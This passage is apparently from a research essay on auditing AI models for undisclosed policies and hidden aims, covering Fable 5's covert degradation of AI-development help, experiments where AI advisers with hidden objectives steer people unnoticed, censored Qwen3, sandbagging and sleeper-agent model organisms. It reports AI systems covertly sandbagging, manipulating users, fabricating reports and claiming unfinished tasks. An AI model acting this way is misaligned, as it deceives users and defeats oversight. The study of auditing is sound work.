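The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much success varies from one trial to the next.

The auditor would need about 580 trials in total, which is feasible for short tasks but expensive if each trial involves building part of a training system. The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a fall from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 trials per model. If the limits applied to only half of the test tasks, the average fall would be five percentage points, and the auditor would need about 1,090 trials per model. On ordinary traffic, with 0.03% of requests affected, the average success rate would fall by only 0.003 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 2.8 billion trials per model.

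#### The missing comparison

Those calculations assume that the auditor also has an unrestricted version of the model. Anthropic could compare the two versions, and did so for its visible safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable 5's trials falling back to Opus 4.8. Because the two models have the same weights, the difference is a reasonable estimate of how much the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on that test.

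Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of vetted partners. Other auditors could have compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 instead, but even a weakened Fable 5 might have beaten it. They could also have checked whether Fable 5 did unusually badly on AI development compared with other programming tasks. This would have been suggestive at best, because the AI development tasks might be harder. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how hard the weakening would be to detect. One thought a well-resourced state would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, but another doubted it because nobody there would have seen the model's full ability on AI development.

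As of December 2026, no one outside Anthropic appears to have measured the hidden limits. There was very little time to do so, because Anthropic had revised the card and the safeguards by 11 June. Independent testers did report on the visible safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks.

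Even these openly declared switches made testing harder. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded them in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they were scoring. With hidden limits, they would have had no log to search. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so scores may soon be out of date.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

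A company might argue that users would complain if a model were working against them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *PNAS*, September 2026) tested how well people notice an AI adviser's hidden objective. Each of 233 people faced a decision with four options, one of which was the best, and rated the options before and after a conversation with an adviser. Some faced financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend.

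One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden objective, which the researchers wrote into its instructions as a score of 100 points if the user chose a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and 0 for the best. A third had both a hidden objective and a set of established manipulation tactics.

The advisers with hidden objectives made the odds that a participant would prefer a worse option about five to eight times as high, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarises the published version. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Adding the manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the shift. The table shows what participants thought of the advisers, using figures from the 2025 version by Sabour and colleagues.

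| Decision | Adviser | Called it helpful | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden objective | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden objective and tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective and tactics | 75.6% | 9.7% |

For emotional decisions, participants found the adviser with only a hidden objective about as helpful as the neutral one. They were less satisfied with it for financial decisions, but a company would have no reason to be alarmed by 86.8% satisfaction unless it also knew the figure for a neutral adviser. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about ulterior motives, so more participants may have been suspicious than the last column shows.

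The decisions were hypothetical, and pushing someone towards a bad choice differs from giving a weaker answer to a technical question. Many of the people affected by Fable 5's limits were also experts, who might be harder to mislead, though two later experiments give little support to that idea.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians work through cases in their own field with an AI instructed to steer them either correctly or harmfully. The share of harmful decisions was 2% when the AI was instructed to steer correctly and 49% when it was instructed to steer harmfully. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the harmfully instructed AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

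The other experiment involved technical work closer to that of Fable 5's users. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference a coding agent to help them analyse data. At each of four analytical decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody was harmed, because the agent argued honestly and neither option was wrong, but an auditor reading the specialists' explanations would have found little sign of its influence.

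### Guarantees about how a model is run

If outsiders cannot learn of a policy in the serving system from the weights or from users, they depend largely on what the company promises and discloses. Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude's behaviour, which requires Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the hidden limits plausibly made the service do what the constitution told the model not to do.

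Forethought, a research organisation, is most concerned that other companies could use the same methods without disclosing them. A company could train a model to be impartial and then make it favour a government whenever a classifier detected a sensitive question. It could apply the change to one political party's supporters, or to a single person, and withdraw it quickly. Governments could also press companies to make such changes, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

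One of Forethought's proposals is a public pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers under certain conditions. An employee who discovered a breach would have a clear reason to report it. This pledge alone would probably have allowed Fable 5's limits, because Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card. Forethought therefore adds that the disclosure must be prominent, not placed in a little-known section of a long document.

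A company could also apply its existing standard for the model to every system in which it runs the model, or write a separate "system spec" for the whole service. The first option would have been a stricter test for Fable 5. If Anthropic's constitution had applied to the serving system as fully as to the model, prominent disclosure elsewhere might not have been enough, because users still would not have known which of their answers were weakened.

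Forethought concedes that voluntary pledges offer rather weak protection and expects outside verification to follow eventually. An inspector verifying such a pledge would need the same access to the serving system as an auditor looking for hidden limits, and would have to keep checking after launch.

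## Establishing the right answer for a deployed model

Outsiders know what Fable 5's hidden limits covered only because Anthropic described them. Most covert policies have no such description, so researchers testing an audit method on a deployed model have to work out the right answer themselves.

### Ignorance, poor recall and suppression

A model that gives a false answer about Tiananmen may be suppressing the truth or may not know it. A researcher who mistakes ignorance for suppression will blame the audit tool for failing to extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

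The usual evidence that a model knows an answer is that it sometimes gives it, and Casademunt and colleagues use this to argue that the Qwen models know what they censor. This evidence is stronger when the answer is harder to guess. A model that picks at random between two plausible answers will be right in at least three of ten replies about 95% of the time, so that result is no evidence of knowledge. With 100 equally plausible answers, guessing would do this well in only about one in 8,800 sets of ten replies. Naming Charter 08 as the manifesto Liu Xiaobo helped to draft is therefore much better evidence than saying that the police watched his family.

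The calculation treats every reply as an independent guess, but a model that doesn't know the answer may keep repeating the same guess. If that guess happens to be right, ten correct replies are hardly better evidence than one. The pooled scoring in the censorship study is also lenient, because a fact counts as stated if the ten replies state it more often than they contradict it. A single lucky mention can therefore be enough if no reply contradicts it.

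The effect of honesty fine-tuning on the smaller Qwen model is harder to explain by lucky guessing. After fine-tuning, the model's answers included far more of the facts, and the share of facts they mostly contradicted fell from 43.8% to 20.2%. If the model had only started guessing more often, it would probably have made more false claims as well.

A model that fails to state a fact may be ignorant of it or suppressing it, but it may also have stored the fact and be unable to retrieve it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of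 the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25% to 33%, even though nobody had trained them to hide these facts. For example, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the band that first played there.

Poor recall complicates the results on censored models. Completion without a chat template puts the question inside a document, much as Calderon and colleagues did to find stored facts, so it could bring out facts that the model recalls poorly but was not trained to hide. When such a technique works, it shows that the model had stored the fact, but not that training had suppressed it.

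Reasoning can partly check whether a model is suppressing facts or failing to recall them. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. In tests by Casademunt and colleagues, switching on reasoning raised the share of facts in a typical Qwen3 32B reply only from 44.9% to 48.3%. Poor recall is therefore probably not the main problem, unless the developers' training censored the reasoning too. The smaller Qwen model can't be used for this comparison because it reasons even when researchers try to prevent it. A better control would be to ask the same model about equally obscure facts with no political significance. If it recalled those much more often, suppression would be the more likely explanation.

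A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence. Qiu and colleagues found keywords in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that were missing from its answers. But those keywords came from the prompt, so they show that the model had started to engage with the topic, not that it knew the facts.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't know something because nobody can get it to say so. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open-weight models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a linear classifier to score answers from the model's activations. For each question they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

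K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

so that K = 1 means the classifier ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to add the right answer to these lists themselves, and the classifier may have favoured it for some reason other than its truth. Even so, ten replies that never mention a fact are weak evidence that the model lacks it.

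### Answer keys written by other models

Any test of a model's knowledge needs a list of true answers. In the test by Casademunt and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini supplied the list, and Gemini 3 Flash checked it and graded the censored models' replies. If GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash make the same factual error, a correct reply loses marks for contradicting the list.

The researchers kept only claims that appeared at least three times in GPT-4.1 mini's 20 answers to a question, which removes random mistakes but not errors the model makes consistently. They also graded GPT-4.1 mini against its own key, though this doesn't test whether the key is true. The model contradicted at least one fact in 3.9% of its replies, and a typical reply stated only 82.0% of the facts. Compared with that 82.0%, Qwen3 32B's 72.3% with few-shot prompting was not far below what an uncensored model would achieve.

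The choice of questions is another problem, because the researchers selected those that drew inaccurate answers, which can result from censorship, ignorance or an unlucky sample. Comparing each technique with a new set of ordinary replies accounts for unlucky samples but not for ignorance. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 write the questions and told it to choose the best-known aspects of each subject. The test therefore covers censorship by Chinese developers that an American model can already predict, and can't reveal a policy that nobody has noticed.

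The lie-detection tests left out ambiguous replies, which was reasonable because people might not agree on them either. But an auditor has to judge these replies too, and those that mix truth with falsehood may be the most misleading. The main results held under both a stricter definition of truthful and untruthful replies and a looser one that excluded no replies. The researchers also cite GPT-4.1 mini's high accuracy as support for their threshold, but that argument is partly circular because GPT-4.1 mini had supplied the facts behind the labels.

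Some political claims can't be settled by looking up a fact. Records can confirm one entry in the answer key, that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, settled in the United States. Another entry is that the lack of a transparent investigation into a police operation at a Hong Kong metro station in August 2019 "further entrenched public suspicion". This may well be true, but it is a judgement about what caused a change in public opinion. A response disputing it would get the same mark as a response denying that the police had been there.

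One remedy is to score events and dates separately from judgements, and to word disputed claims as reports of what someone has said. It is easier to check whether a human rights group accused the police of something than whether the accusation is fair. The Qwen models' instructions for judging their own answers already included a similar distinction, since a false claim did not count as an error if the answer presented it only as someone else's view.

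### A measured effect with an unknown cause

Even when researchers can measure a behaviour reliably, they may not know whether anyone intended it. For example, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks and varied only the phrase in the instructions that said who the code was for. It used the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's own service, so the service's filters could not have affected the results.

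Without such a phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

The size of the effect is uncertain. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases with five replies per task, so each combination had only 250 replies. With 121 comparisons, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all stood out. A language model judged whether the code was secure, and its verdicts were correct for 91% of 85 replies that a person had also graded. Its mistakes could have created the difference only if they were more common on the politically sensitive prompts.

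If the effect is real, it has several possible causes. DeepSeek could have trained the model to write worse code for these groups, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. It suggests instead that political training taught R1 to associate the names with something bad, and that this association affected its code too. R1 may also have seen little good code connected with Tibet. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to tell which explanation is right. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs had a similar bias, often a stronger one, although Naseh and colleagues had found almost no open censorship in it. The amount of open censorship is therefore a poor guide to the effect on code.

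The evidence about refusals is clearer. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Before it refused, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the answer, often with pieces of code, and sometimes a remark that the group was sensitive. This shows that R1 could do the task and withheld the result. CrowdStrike reports nothing comparable for the insecure code.

An answer key for a deployed model should describe behaviour, and give auditors credit for a claim about intent only if there is separate evidence of it. An experiment can check whether R1 writes less secure code for customers in Tibet, but not whether DeepSeek is deliberately sabotaging them.

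### What disclosures and experiments can certify

The developer is the best source on intent. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's hidden limits established that the policy existed and was deliberate, and which requests it was meant to affect. No outside experiment could have shown all of this. But a developer discloses only what it knows and chooses to share, and its description may not match what the policy does in practice.

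Published training data, such as the list of 36 kinds of request that Tulu 3 was trained to refuse, is more detailed, but it records what the developers tried to teach, which may differ from what the model learnt. The crawler used by Rager and colleagues did not find six of the 36, including requests in which a user shares a dream or a challenge. The crawler may have overlooked these refusals, or Tulu may not reliably refuse such requests. The model may also have learnt to refuse topics that are not on the list.

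Measured counterfactuals, like those of Karvonen and colleagues, establish how much a prompt edit changes a behaviour. The measurement is valid no matter how weak the agent that suggested the edit, but it does not identify which computation inside the model produced the behaviour or which training data led to it.

CrowdStrike's test is also a counterfactual experiment, but CHIVE's settings would have missed the effect. The reference to Tibet changed the rate by 8.2 percentage points, well within the 15 that Karvonen and colleagues treat as no difference. With a true rate of 19%, the typical random error in a sample of 30 replies is about 7 points, nearly as large as the effect. Certifying subtle policies this way therefore takes many more replies. By the approximation used for Fable 5's hidden limits, an auditor would need about 410 replies to each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance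 of detecting an effect of this size.

The edit also has to isolate the right cause. Replacing "Tibet" with "the USA" changes wealth and language as well as politics. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once, but such changes are hard to avoid when swapping place names. An auditor would therefore have to compare Tibet with many other places.

### Unplanned behaviour in model organisms

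Model organisms can also have behaviours that are missing from the answer key, whether inherited from the original model or added by accident. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues found invented user messages in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they scanned before they corrected the faulty training data in AuditBench.

The scan also flagged other odd behaviours, but the researchers attributed these to chance because they appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new replies. Even after the correction, the retrained models differed from the original Llama model in unintended ways. They sometimes went off topic or made up details they had no information about, such as PRISM-4's parameter count.

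The problem is milder for a model with an implanted behaviour than for a deployed model, because the researchers know at least one right answer. They also have the original model and all the data they added. They can check whether an unexpected behaviour was already in the original and, if it wasn't, search the data for a cause, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Outsiders studying a deployed model usually can't do either.

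### Scoring against an incomplete list

An incomplete answer key affects the two standard measures of an audit differently. Recall is the share of real hidden behaviours that the audit finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose a model is known to censor 12 topics, and an audit reports 20, including nine of those 12. Recall on the known topics is 9/12, or 75%.

Precision depends on the other 11 reports. They may be false alarms, or they may be real topics that nobody had listed. If r of them are real,

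precision = (9 + r) / 20

which lies anywhere from 45% to 100%. The true recall is uncertain too, because every new topic also lengthens the list of things to find. If u real topics are missing from both the list and the audit,

recall = (9 + r) / (12 + r + u)

| Unlisted reports that are real (r) | Precision | Recall if u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 75% |
| 5 | 70% | 82% |
| 11 | 100% | 87% |

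The researchers can narrow the range for precision by checking the 11 reports. For refusals this is fairly easy, since they can ask the model several new questions on each topic and compare its answers with those of an uncensored model. If seven of the reports are correct, precision is 16/20, or 80%. Checking reports can't determine u, because u counts the topics that nobody has reported.

### Estimating how many topics nobody found

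The overlap between the findings of two audits of the same model can help estimate how many covert policies it has. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one audit finds 20 censored topics, another finds 15, and 10 topics appear in both. The second audit has found half of the first audit's topics. If it finds half of all the topics there are, its 15 must be half of the total, so the total is about 30:

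N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the audits have found 25 different topics, which suggests that about five remain.

The estimate assumes that the audits are independent, meaning that a topic found by the first is no more likely than any other topic to be found by the second. This is rarely true, because some topics are easier to find. Suppose the model censors 100 topics, of which 10 are famous and 90 are obscure. Both audits find all the famous topics. The first also finds 10 obscure topics at random, and the second finds five at random. The chance that they share no obscure topics is about 55%. If they share none, the audits again find 20 and 15 topics with 10 in common, and the formula again gives 30, although the real number is 100.

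The results on Tulu 3 are a real example. The crawler built by Rager and colleagues found 30 of the 36 kinds of request on the list, and asking the model directly found 28 of those 30. The formula would have given an estimated total of (30 × 28) / 28 = 30, missing the other six. Both methods found everything in categories such as privacy and harmful language. Most of what they missed concerned users who talked to the model as if it were a person.

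Other errors push the estimate up. If one audit covers history and the other covers current politics, their findings will overlap little, even if each audit has found most of the topics in its own area. False alarms have the same effect, because two audits are unlikely to make the same ones. If five of the first audit's 20 topics were false alarms and none of those were among the 10 shared topics, the corrected estimate would be 15 × 15 / 10, or about 23.

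The auditors also have to agree on what counts as one topic, such as whether the Tiananmen protests and the man who stood in front of the tanks are one topic or two. Rager and colleagues found that no single threshold for similarity in meaning separated duplicates from distinct topics, so they had a language model group them. The estimate is probably best used as a warning. If two quite different audits have little in common, many topics probably remain to be found, but if they overlap almost completely, the auditors may have found everything or may share the same blind spots.

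### Auditors who already know the policy

Shared blind spots are especially likely if both auditors start from the same public knowledge. A language model trained on text about Chinese censorship can list Tiananmen, Tibet and Falun Gong without examining the model under audit. Its report may be accurate, but it is weak evidence that the audit would find a policy nobody had written about.

The audited model may have been trained on the same articles, so when the crawler makes it list forbidden topics, it could name subjects that other systems are reported to censor. Rager and colleagues also warn that a prefill can introduce the evaluator's bias. Their separate test for refusals removes false entries but doesn't add topics that the model left out.

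Contamination also gets worse with time. Casademunt and colleagues published their questions, reference facts and transcripts, which lets others repeat the work. Later language models, including investigator agents and new versions of the censored models, may learn from this material. A developer could also train a model to answer those 90 questions well without changing the rest of its policy.

Using events more recent than the agent's training data partly avoids this problem, but the group that tried it found only one suitable fact. A more widely applicable check is to have the agent write a report before it has any contact with the model. In the invented example, if the agent can already name nine of the 12 known topics, the audit's 75% recall is no evidence that the method works. Researchers could also include an uncensored model and tell the agent that it came from the same developer.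 If the agent reports censorship in that model, it is repeating what it has read.

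## Which test models resemble the cases auditors worry about

Censored Qwen3 is a natural test model and AuditBench's models are artificial, but that difference alone doesn't show which is the better guide to a future audit. Ecological validity is how far a test's results hold in the real setting it represents. To argue that a test model has it, a researcher has to name the real case, identify which of its properties affect the audit tool, and show that the test model shares them. Fable 5's hidden limits were a real policy with real users, but they would have been useless for testing a tool that reads the model's weights, because Anthropic had put the limits in the serving system.

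The real cases also differ from one another. Some are policies that a developer wants but does not disclose. Others are dishonest behaviours that training produced even though nobody wanted them. Casademunt and colleagues cite an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which made up a report of search results, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have finished tasks it had not done. Many auditors worry most about a future model that has an aim of its own and hides it well. A test model that closely resembles one of these cases may barely resemble the others.

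### Four kinds of model compared

The table compares two kinds of model organism with the two deployed cases.

| | Sleeper agents | AuditBench models | Censored Qwen3 | Claude Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the behaviour arose | Researchers fine-tuned the model to misbehave after a trigger | Researchers trained the model on conversations or invented documents | The developer trained the model to censor Chinese politics | Anthropic decided to limit help with frontier AI development |
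| Is it in the weights? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the weights shared with Mythos 5 |
| Does the model hide it when asked? | It behaves normally until the trigger appears | Yes, after training against confession | Partly: when asked, the 32B model admitted to 78% of its untruthful replies and the 8B model to 21% | Unknown, but users received no notice |
| How capable is the model? | Claude models from before 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 14B | Mid-sized and small open models, though larger censored models exist | Among the strongest public models of 2026 |
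| What does the auditor know beforehand? | The trigger and the behaviour, in Anthropic's own tests | That the model has one planted behaviour | That the model censors, and roughly which subjects | The subject of the limits, but not how much worse the answers are |

Somebody intended the behaviour in all four cases, so they are a poor match for dishonesty that training produces by accident. The natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues collected, such as Gemma's misreading of code, are closer in this respect, but nobody had trained those models to hide anything.

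AuditBench is more realistic than the deployed models in what the auditor knows beforehand. Its investigator agent has to work out what kind of behaviour it is looking for, whereas almost anyone who audits Qwen3 already knows.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B are much less capable than the models that developers now audit before release. This gap may matter little for censorship, since the best black-box techniques also worked on much larger Chinese models. It probably matters more for a model with a hidden aim, which would need considerable ability to work out when someone is testing it.

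### The case for deployed models

Casademunt and colleagues worry that when researchers train a model to lie, the implanted behaviour may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the technique under test, or may be unlike whatever produces false answers in production models. A censored model avoids the second problem if the auditor is looking for a developer's policy, because its censorship is such a policy. It probably reduces the first problem too, although its developer may also have used a narrow set of training examples, which could make the censorship easy to detect.

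Sheshadri and colleagues trained AuditBench's models against an automated interrogator that used adversarial prompts and prefills, and then measured how well auditors did using prompts and prefills. The results therefore depend partly on which attacks the interrogator had covered. Qwen3's developers presumably wanted to satisfy regulators and did not shape its behaviour with any particular audit tool in mind. This difference may be one reason why user-turn sampling, which had worked on several model organisms, did worse on Qwen3 than ordinary questions did.

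Deployed models also have real users. A developer has to keep its product useful, so it is unlikely to release a model that recites invented documents in unrelated answers, as some AuditBench models do. Auditing a deployed model can also produce findings that matter to its users. If a tool finds a new censored subject in Qwen3, that is useful even if the tool never works on another model.

Researchers still influence the result, because they choose the models and the questions. Casademunt and colleagues left out a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, because it gave false answers much less often than R1 itself. They expect that abliteration, which suppresses refusals, would easily have come first if they had chosen questions that Qwen3 always refused. On the questions they chose, it did much worse than the best technique on the smaller model. The ranking of the techniques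 therefore depends on which questions researchers choose, even when they have not modified the model.

### Objections to using censorship

A censored model carries out its developer's policy, and nothing suggests that it has a plan of its own. This is no objection to using it to test audits for undisclosed policies, but it matters for audits for hidden aims, because the two kinds of concealment could fail in different ways. A model that has only learnt how to answer certain questions may stop censoring when the format changes, for example when the question appears inside a document. A model that hides an aim for a reason might recognise that the reason still applies in the new format. But it would also have to keep track of the aim and decide when to hide it, which might leave more for a white-box tool to find. Depending on the tool, success on Qwen3 could therefore overstate or understate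 how well it would work on a model with a hidden aim.

The censorship may also be weakly trained. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since two simple techniques got past the censorship even in the largest models they tested. They also suggest, more hopefully, that current frontier models cannot withstand these techniques, which may therefore help to audit future models. To distinguish between these explanations, auditors could try the same techniques on requests the developer has clearly trained the model hard to refuse, such as those for dangerous technical instructions. If the techniques worked equally well there, weak censorship training would be a less likely explanation.

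The range of subjects is narrow as well. The 90 test questions cover 12 subjects, with between two and ten questions on each, and all of them concern Chinese politics. Questions on one subject tend to give similar results, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. If n is the number of questions, m the average number per subject and r the correlation between results on the same subject, the equivalent number of independent questions is roughly

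n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 90 questions, 7.5 per subject and an invented within-subject correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 90 / 2.95, or about 31 questions. Even this is generous for generalising to other covert policies, because all 12 subjects may come under a single policy. AuditBench, by contrast, has 14 quite different behaviours.

CHIVE, the method that Karvonen and colleagues used to find natural behaviours, could widen the range of test cases. Its screening step can look for a chosen type of behaviour, such as flattery or signs that a model suspects a test. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars with Claude Opus, and a cheaper model can run successful ones for less than a tenth of that. In reasoning models, CHIVE also found cases, which nobody had implanted, where the written reasoning did not reflect what had caused the answer. These cases are closer to concealment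 than a coding mistake is.

### The case for model organisms

Hubinger and colleagues made the original case for model organisms in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a few months before *Sleeper Agents*. At the time, there was almost no strong evidence about models that deceive their trainers. The drawback of waiting for a real example was that a model that deceived well would also evade the tests meant to find it. Hubinger and colleagues proposed starting with models known to be deceptive, either because researchers had designed them that way or because the experiment included a way to check. One way to check is to give the model a private scratchpad for its reasoning, which the training process never scores.

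Researchers who build their own test models can try every detection method on a danger that no released model has yet shown. If a method works, they can build a model whose behaviour is harder to detect, and if it fails, they can use the same model to improve it. They can also vary one condition at a time, such as how much information the model has about its situation, how much adversarial training it has had, or how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to map which combinations of these conditions lead to misalignment. Outsiders can't vary these conditions in a deployed model, because the developer has already chosen them and often hasn't published the choices.

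*Model Organisms of Misalignment* also has a scale of realism with four levels:

1. A model can show the behaviour if researchers explicitly train or instruct it to.
2. The behaviour appears in special circumstances that make it more likely.
3. The behaviour appears in ordinary training.
4. The behaviour appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

The plan was to begin with as much help as the model needed and gradually remove it. Sleeper agents and AuditBench models are at the first level. Anthropic's chocolate-loving model is arguably at the second, because it exploited some reward-model errors that nobody had trained it to exploit. Censored Qwen3 is hard to place. It came from a commercial training process, which suggests the third level, but its developer probably taught it the behaviour deliberately, as researchers do with first-level models. The scale measures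 how much help a behaviour needed to appear, and a deployed model can rank low on it but be realistic in other ways.

Hubinger and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own proposal, that the mechanism in a model organism may differ from the one behind real misalignment. For example, a model that pursues another goal because it was instructed to may respond differently to treatment from one that acquired the goal in pretraining. They recommended producing the same behaviour in many ways and looking for conclusions that hold across all of them.

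### What the evidence on training recipes adds

Current audit tools do not yet meet that condition, since Szablewski and colleagues found that the tools' success depended heavily on the training recipe.

Using many recipes prevents a researcher from trusting a tool that works on only one of them, but it leaves open which recipe is most like the real case. Suppose tool A finds 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents and 20% in models trained on conversations, while tool B finds 45% in both. If p is the share of document models in the benchmark, tool A has the higher average when

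80p + 20(1 − p) > 45

which is true when p is above about 42%. In this invented example, the researchers decide which tool wins when they decide how many models of each kind to include. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models.

Quality checks can rule out some bad test models. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all reported how often the model showed the intended behaviour, but only four reported a test of general knowledge. *Sleeper Agents* was one of the four, and its models' scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose or fell by about 1% to 6%. By this measure, the models were still fairly normal assistants, even though their hidden behaviour was unusually easy to read from their activations.

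Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could optimise too hard for their measures of realism, which are only proxies. The measures also don't test quite what an auditor needs to know, because they compare a model organism with the model it came from. A perfect score means training changed little besides the behaviour. A real misaligned model might have acquired its aim over months of training that changed everything else too, and there would be no nearly identical honest version to compare it with.

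A test model can also be too hard to catch. The AI Security Institute says that the password-locked models in its sandbagging game may not represent how real sandbagging would emerge, and that deceptive models might be easier to catch in practice. The blue team's failure is therefore weaker evidence against reading transcripts than it first appears. The game may also overstate the usefulness of its most successful method, which needed a correct solution to train on. The institute notes that this may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. For example, a developer who suspected a model of sandbagging on a research project might have no correct solution to train it on.

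### Training a behaviour in with everything else

A compromise is to train the behaviour into a model during full post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant. As with a model organism, the researchers would write the policy and know what auditors should find, but the model would learn the policy alongside its ordinary skills. The researchers could also train a control model on the unaltered data. Comparing the two would show which oddities came from ordinary training, and the researchers could give auditors both models without saying which was benign.

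Szablewski and colleagues have come closest to this with integrated DPO. Only the Italian-food model learnt its behaviour from rewritten versions of the original data. They added examples from another dataset for the submarine models. The model trained on false facts about cakes required wholly synthetic examples, so even its integrated version learnt from the kind of invented data the method was meant to avoid.

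Integrated DPO leaves the rest of post-training unchanged, and Szablewski and colleagues warn that behaviours learned in other stages may leave quite different traces. Their models are probably too small to show sophisticated behaviour such as strategic deception.

A full run on a larger model would need the original training data and a lot of computing power. Few developers publish their data, so the large AI companies are best placed to do this. They could add a harmless secret policy to one branch of a run they were already planning. Szablewski and colleagues suggest distillation from a DPO-trained model as a less demanding way to get models that are at least as hard to interpret. That difficulty doesn't make the models realistic, though, because a distilled model still learns its behaviour in a separate last step, and tools may struggle with it for reasons that don't apply to a deployed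 model.

Researchers would still choose the behaviour in a full run, so the model would not have developed the aim by itself. The run would mainly produce a better stand-in for a developer's covert policy, and even that is an assumption until someone checks whether audit tools perform the same on such a model as on a deployed one.

### Testing whether results carry over

The most direct check on ecological validity is to rank the same tools on both kinds of model and compare the rankings. Spearman's correlation does this with a single number. If there are n tools and d is the difference between a tool's two ranks,

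ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five tools rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on model organisms and 2, 5, 1, 3, 4 on deployed models. The squared differences are 1, 9, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 16, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 0.2

The best tool on model organisms is second best on deployed models, so a developer who chose it would do reasonably well. However, the tool ranked second on model organisms is the worst on deployed models. Two random rankings of five tools would agree at least this well about 39% of the time, so the result is barely evidence of any relationship. With only five tools, the rankings would have to be identical or exactly reversed to pass the usual 5% significance test. With 13 toolkits, as on AuditBench, a correlation of about 0.56 would be enough.

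As of December 2026, no study seems to have ranked the same tools on both kinds of model. Published results allow a rough comparison, because Sheshadri et al. and Casademunt et al. tested five similar approaches. The AuditBench ranks below use the overall success rate, with the scaffolded versions of the first three approaches. The Qwen3 ranks use the share of facts recovered over ten replies.

| Approach | Rank on AuditBench | Rank on Qwen3 32B | Rank on Qwen3 VL 8B |
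|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User-turn sampling | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Prefilling | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary questions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Steering towards honesty | 5 | 2 | 2 |

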